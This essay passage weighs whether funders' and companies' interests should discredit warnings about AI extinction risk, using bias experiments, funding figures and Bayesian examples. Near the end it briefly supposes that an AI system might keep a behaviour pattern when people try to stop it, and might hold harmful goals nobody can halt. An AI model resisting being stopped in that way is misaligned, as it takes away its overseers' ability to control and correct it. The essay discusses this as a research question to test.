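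A larger reward for accuracy may not reduce bias much either. When Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from €5 to €50, the bias in factual beliefs did not fall, and the bias in confidence fell by an amount that could be due to chance. People forecasting extinction by 2100 can't expect to receive even the smaller prize in time to use it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, doubt that losing in court teaches litigants to correct their self-serving bias. A litigant would have to do worse than she expected many times before she blamed her own judgement, because it is easier to blame unfair judges. In their earlier experiments, telling participants about the bias had no effect. Participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think that they were immune themselves. Existential-risk researchers never get even one outcome to compare with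 their expectations, and reading about self-serving bias probably won't cure theirs.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did work in one experiment. Babcock and colleagues gave 98 business students the same lawsuit and asked half of the pairs to do this before negotiating. In those pairs, the average gap between the two sides' guesses about the judge's award was about $4,700, compared with $21,800 in the other pairs, and 96% reached a settlement, compared with 65%. A funder could similarly ask applicants for the best reasons to think that another danger is greater. Applicants would have an incentive to give weak reasons, so whoever decides the grants should not see the answers.

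In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, people who disagreed about AI spent weeks studying the other side's case. If bias from having a side to defend were the main reason they disagreed, this should have narrowed the gap between them more than it did. Either studying the other side's case works only on opinions formed within the past hour, or most of the disagreement has another cause.

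## When a motive is a reason to doubt a belief

Defending a side for 15 minutes shifts a debater's sincere beliefs slightly. People in the public dispute over AI infer much more from their opponents' interests, treating them as grounds for ignoring what those opponents say. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Commentators attributed warnings like his to donors, marketing or the coming election. People who shared his worry pointed out how much money some doubters had in AI.

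### Whether donors bought the fear

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, argued in *Wired* in 2022 that rich backers of effective altruism were steering AI research in the name of saving humanity. In *Techdirt* in 2023, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calculated that effective altruist funders, mainly Open Philanthropy, had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to reduce existential risk from AI. She added that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

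By late 2025 her total had passed $1 billion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, used her research to accuse a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI, as the journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

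There is good evidence that money bought attention. All the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single collaboration with a paid creator got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Over the past decade, donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Some supporters give the movement as much credit as its critics do. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending an effective altruism conference in October 2026, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He and the critics agree that the movement spread the concern, but disagree about whether that discredits it.

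The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that anyone willing to spend money on distant dangers has outsized influence because so few others are involved. Hardly any interest groups form around dangers that seem decades away, and voters seldom reward a politician for preventing a disaster. He expects scholars to gravitate towards very rich donors unless other foundations offer them an alternative. His explanation would apply just as well to a donor who cared about nuclear war as to one who cares about AI.

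The polling is much weaker evidence that donors changed what Americans believe, because China and the United States differ in so many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the fears the billionaires talk about. If a campaign about extinction had succeeded, we would expect extinction to be people's main worry. Much of the money also paid for something other than persuasion. In a critical position paper, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, describes $336 million from Open Philanthropy as funding for alignment research, although it thinks such spending helps to push democratic governance and the environment down the agenda. And Bostrom was writing about machine intelligence 12 years before Weiss-Blatt's count begins.

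Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideas instead of the money in a 2024 paper, which *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. They argue that the wish to build human-level AI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that people in this movement use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she was mainly interested in the eugenics. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the common reply that preventing an AI catastrophe can be worthwhile whatever else the people who developed the idea believed.

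### Whether companies profit from it

A company that warns about its own product may also be advertising it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Bristow and colleagues add that talk of extinction can attract recruits, draw attention away from copyright and surveillance, and lead to rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking such rules, calling its approach a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*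 reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

Not all the critics think anyone is lying. Serazio says the sales pitch may be unintentional and the risk real. Richard Seymour, who attacks the warnings in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Coxon believes what he says. He thinks the same of Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* offers a theory of how such people came to believe their own warnings, which is that the industry promoted a myth of its own genius so successfully that it believed it too.

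The fullest defence is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that Dario Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, that Elon Musk warned about it in 2014, and that Sam Altman did so in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. So they can't have got the belief from running AI companies. The belief could still help them now, and it helped Altman early on, because fear of what others might build was part of the case for founding OpenAI. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are also more likely than others to start AI companies.

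Alexander adds that researchers without company ties are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure depends on the question, but even the 5% median that AI Impacts found is high, and most of these researchers have no AI model to sell.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that a company using extinction as marketing would want its employees to talk about it, but employees of AI companies say their employers discourage them from doing so. This is good evidence against a coordinated campaign, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a company wants its chief executive to discuss the danger in carefully chosen words and everyone else to keep quiet. Together, the replies make it very unlikely that the warnings are insincere, though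 they do less to show that the companies gain nothing from giving them.

### The doubters have interests too

Sacks told CBS News in September 2026 (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that politicians had a reason to amplify it before an election. He has invested in companies including SpaceX and Facebook, whose parent company builds AI models. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software, accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans. President Trump, speaking to a conference through the phone of Nvidia's chief executive, called the danger a hoax.

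The sums on this side are far larger. At Anthropic's listing price, a 1% fall in its value would cost shareholders $15 billion, about 15 times the total Weiss-Blatt had counted by 2025. But Anthropic's own chief executive is among those who issue the warnings, so the size of a person's stake doesn't show which view it gives them a reason to hold. Sacks's views don't simply follow his financial interests either. Although he is a technology investor, he told AI companies in the same interview that they shouldn't build the technology if they couldn't control it.

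A modest income can also depend on holding a view. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) tells readers that 97 more paid subscriptions would cover the year's bills. The journalist Karl Bode (2026) also asks for subscriptions in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*. Alexander has paying readers too, many of them sympathetic to effective altruism. If a motive were enough to refute a view, the claim that AI might well destroy humanity and the claim that it won't would both be false.

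### How much a motive should count

Judging a claim false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Adelstein avoids it when he says of AI risk that wealthy people's agreement "isn't an argument against it". But most people can't assess the danger from AI or a new virus for themselves, so they rely on specialists. A specialist's word is evidence only if she would have said something different had the facts been different, and a motive can make her less likely to do so.

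Take someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular risk is grave. She asks a researcher, who would call it grave with probability 0.9 if it is, and with probability f if it isn't. If the researcher calls it grave, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f).

The table gives the result for four researchers who differ only in how readily they would raise a false alarm. The probabilities are invented.

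| The researcher | f | Estimate after she calls the risk grave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loses something by saying so | 0.05 | 67% |
| Has no stake | 0.2 | 33% |
| Gains by saying so | 0.6 | 14% |
| Would be equally likely to say so either way | 0.9 | 10% |

Even the least reliable researcher in the table leaves the estimate at 10%. Her warning would lower it only if she were more likely to call a risk grave when it was minor than when it was grave, and a financial interest hardly ever has that effect. Listeners who learn that a donor pays for a warning are therefore mistaken if they conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought before hearing the warning. At most, the funding justifies returning to their original estimate.

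The same arithmetic works for people who say a risk is minor. Suppose they would all say so with probability 0.9 if it were minor. Hearing it from someone with no stake, who would say so with probability 0.2 even if the risk were serious, lowers the estimated chance that it is serious from 10% to 2.4%. Hearing it from an investor, who would say so with probability 0.6 if the risk were serious, lowers the estimate only to 6.9%. Hearing it from someone who loses by saying so, and would do so with probability 0.05 if the risk were serious, lowers it to 0.6%.

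The result depends on how much an interest raises f, and 0.6 may be far too high. If a researcher's job distorts her judgement only as much as being assigned a side distorted the debaters', f rises from 0.2 to about 0.22, and her statement still raises the probability from 10% to 31%. A bigger effect would have to come from years of repetition, from fear of losing a grant, or from employers who choose people with a particular view.

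### Ten researchers are not always ten witnesses

If ten researchers with no stake in a conclusion reached it independently, their agreement would raise the estimated probability that it is true from 10% to more than 99.99%. If all ten took it from one book without questioning it, their agreement would add no evidence beyond the book itself. If the book is as reliable as one researcher with no stake, the estimate would rise to 33%.

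Usually nobody knows which of these has happened, and even a small suspicion of copying matters a lot. If there is a 10% chance that all ten researchers are repeating one source and a 90% chance that each worked it out alone, their agreement raises the estimate to only 69%. With 30 researchers in agreement, the estimate falls to 42%, because 30 independent researchers would include at least one dissenter 96% of the time even if the risk were grave. Unanimity is therefore evidence of copying. In this simple model, agreement among nine of ten researchers is far more convincing than agreement among all ten, because a single dissenter proves that the group didn't copy.

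Sharing a funder causes a different problem. If a donor considers 50 independent researchers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly thinking a risk is grave, on average ten will think so. If the donor hires those ten, all of them will be sincere, and none will have copied anyone or changed their mind for money. Their agreement is still almost worthless as evidence to an outsider who doesn't know about the other 40. Staff at Open Philanthropy suggested some of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, so that group's agreement should be discounted similarly. The same would apply to a panel of sceptics chosen by a technology investor.

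### People who paid to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he could have lost $2 million in equity. Astral Codex Ten presents him and Coxon, who probably gave up millions, as evidence that the fear of AI isn't a corporate plot. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster. American courts use similar reasoning about sacrifice. They generally bar second-hand testimony, but make an exception for a statement so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. The exception covers damage to the speaker's money or property and exposure to legal liability, but not the loss of her friends' good opinion.

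What friends think matters a lot here. In the AI-safety community, someone who leaves a company and warns the world can expect admiration, and perhaps another job. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR, where many colleagues presumably share his concerns. Coxon went on a media tour. Bode notes that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had less of a career there to give up than a long-serving employee. Still, $2 million is a substantial sacrifice, and few people would give up so much for applause. But the right value of f depends on everything the speaker expected to gain and lose, including respect.

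Torres's case is similar. Torres worked on existential risk, spent time at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and then turned against effective altruism. Giving up any chance of support from the movement's donors made Torres's early criticism more credible. Torres now has readers who pay for more of the same criticism, and would lose many of them by deciding that effective altruism was right after all. A person's incentives for making the same claim can change completely in a few years.

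The public also hears about some resignations more than others. An employee who leaves because she fears extinction makes the news, while one who leaves because she has decided the fear is exaggerated probably takes another job quietly. The 67% figure applies to a researcher whom the listener picked in advance. In a company of 5,000 people where f is 0.05, about 250 would accept a personal loss to speak out even if the risk were minor, so the public learns little from the news that one of them has resigned. An anonymous survey of everyone who left the main AI companies in the past three years could estimate the proportion who would do so, which would be far more informative.

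People can also speak against their own interest without resigning, by criticising their own side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action, a group that wants AI companies to be more open, passed at least $5.5 million to political campaign groups without naming the donors. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so this criticism deserves more weight than the same complaint from Sacks.

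### The other three dangers

Interests of this kind surround every large risk, though the public accusations have concentrated on AI. The table gives examples from each field.

| Danger | Who gains if it seems grave | Who gains if it seems minor | Someone whose statement would cost her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Safety researchers, and perhaps AI companies | Investors who want to avoid regulation | A safety researcher who says another risk is worse |
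| Engineered pandemics | Biosecurity groups and vaccine makers | Virologists who do risky experiments | A virologist who wants her own experiments banned |
| Nuclear war | Disarmament groups | Defenders of a large arsenal | A weapons designer who accepts nuclear winter |
| Climate change | Climate scientists and clean-energy companies | Oil and gas producers | An oil-company scientist who warns about warming |

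The last example is real. Exxon's scientists privately forecast global warming from the late 1970s, and Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes showed in *Science* in 2023 that most of their forecasts were accurate. Nobody could say that these scientists were trying to please environmental donors, so their forecasts are good evidence of warming. But they didn't claim that warming would end humanity, and their work isn't evidence for that.

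One person can have conflicting interests. A virologist has a motive to believe that natural viruses are dangerous, since that makes her work important, and also a motive to believe that laboratories rarely leak. Her warnings therefore deserve less weight when they are about the next natural pandemic and more when they are about laboratory accidents. Similarly, a weapons laboratory gains if people fear an enemy's missiles and loses if they fear its own.

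The weight a researcher's statement deserves as evidence can also change over time. When the US government supported climate science, a sceptic could suggest that researchers were telling their funder what it wanted to hear. Since 2025, an American climate scientist who publicly calls warming a grave danger risks annoying the government that pays her. If she said the same thing in 2015, her statement is better evidence now than it was then, even without new data.

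### Explaining a belief away

In philosophy, a debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), divides such arguments into two claims. The first is that something caused the belief, and the second is that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. People who make the accusation about donors often make only the first claim. Money did help to spread concern about AI, but it has also helped to spread true beliefs, such as the belief that smoking causes cancer.

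To complete the argument, a critic would have to show that the donors would have backed AI safety even if the danger were small. Evidence for this might include signs that a donor had never considered another risk or stood to profit from the choice. Drezner suggests that billionaires got their ideas about existential risk from bad science fiction. If he is right, their beliefs had a cause unrelated to the size of the danger. The contests that the FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy held for arguments against their own views are evidence against the critic's argument, because donors who didn't care what was true would have had little reason to hold them.

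Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), is sceptical that learning the cause of a belief does much to undermine it by itself. One case in this literature comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a technical distinction between two kinds of truth. Students at Harvard mostly rejected it, and Cohen suspected that he would have too if he had gone there. On White's account, much of what should trouble someone in Cohen's position is that equally able people have considered the question and disagree. The disagreement would be a problem even if nobody knew why either group believed what it did.

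An AI-safety researcher who suspects that she would have put nuclear war first if she had joined a different institute is in the same position. Thinking about her own history won't help her much, but she can look at what capable people with a different history believe. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI above nuclear war, but their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts', which is a reason to doubt her sense of how large the danger is.

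### When the argument can be checked

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers she has taken it should stop trusting the belief, even though it is true. Once she has read a few histories of the battle, she can believe it again.

A motive is a weaker reason to doubt a claim when readers can check the argument themselves. Anyone with a climate model can test how much a given amount of soot would cool the Earth, even if the scientist who first calculated it had campaigned against nuclear weapons. Seymour argues in Jacobin that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, and that predictions of disaster confuse patterns in a system's behaviour with intentions that cause it. His politics don't affect whether he is right. One possible reply is that a pattern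 of behaviour can be dangerous, whether or not we call it an intention, if it persists when people try to stop it. Testers can find out whether a particular model behaves this way, and their funders' views are also irrelevant if they publish enough for others to repeat the test.

A reader who checks every argument she meets may still get a distorted view, because she can't check arguments that nobody had the time or money to write. Paying someone capable to write the strongest case for each neglected danger would help more than any inquiry into researchers' motives.

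Few people can check the whole case for prioritising one risk. The case for AI depends on several claims, including that much more capable systems will arrive, that some will have harmful goals, and that nobody will be able to stop them. A computer scientist might check and accept the first two claims but have to ask specialists about the third. Suppose she thought the third claim was 10% likely beforehand, and the only specialists available gain from saying yes. If they say yes, she should raise her estimate to about 14%, using the same invented figures as before. The whole case can't be more probable than that, however carefully she has checked the rest.
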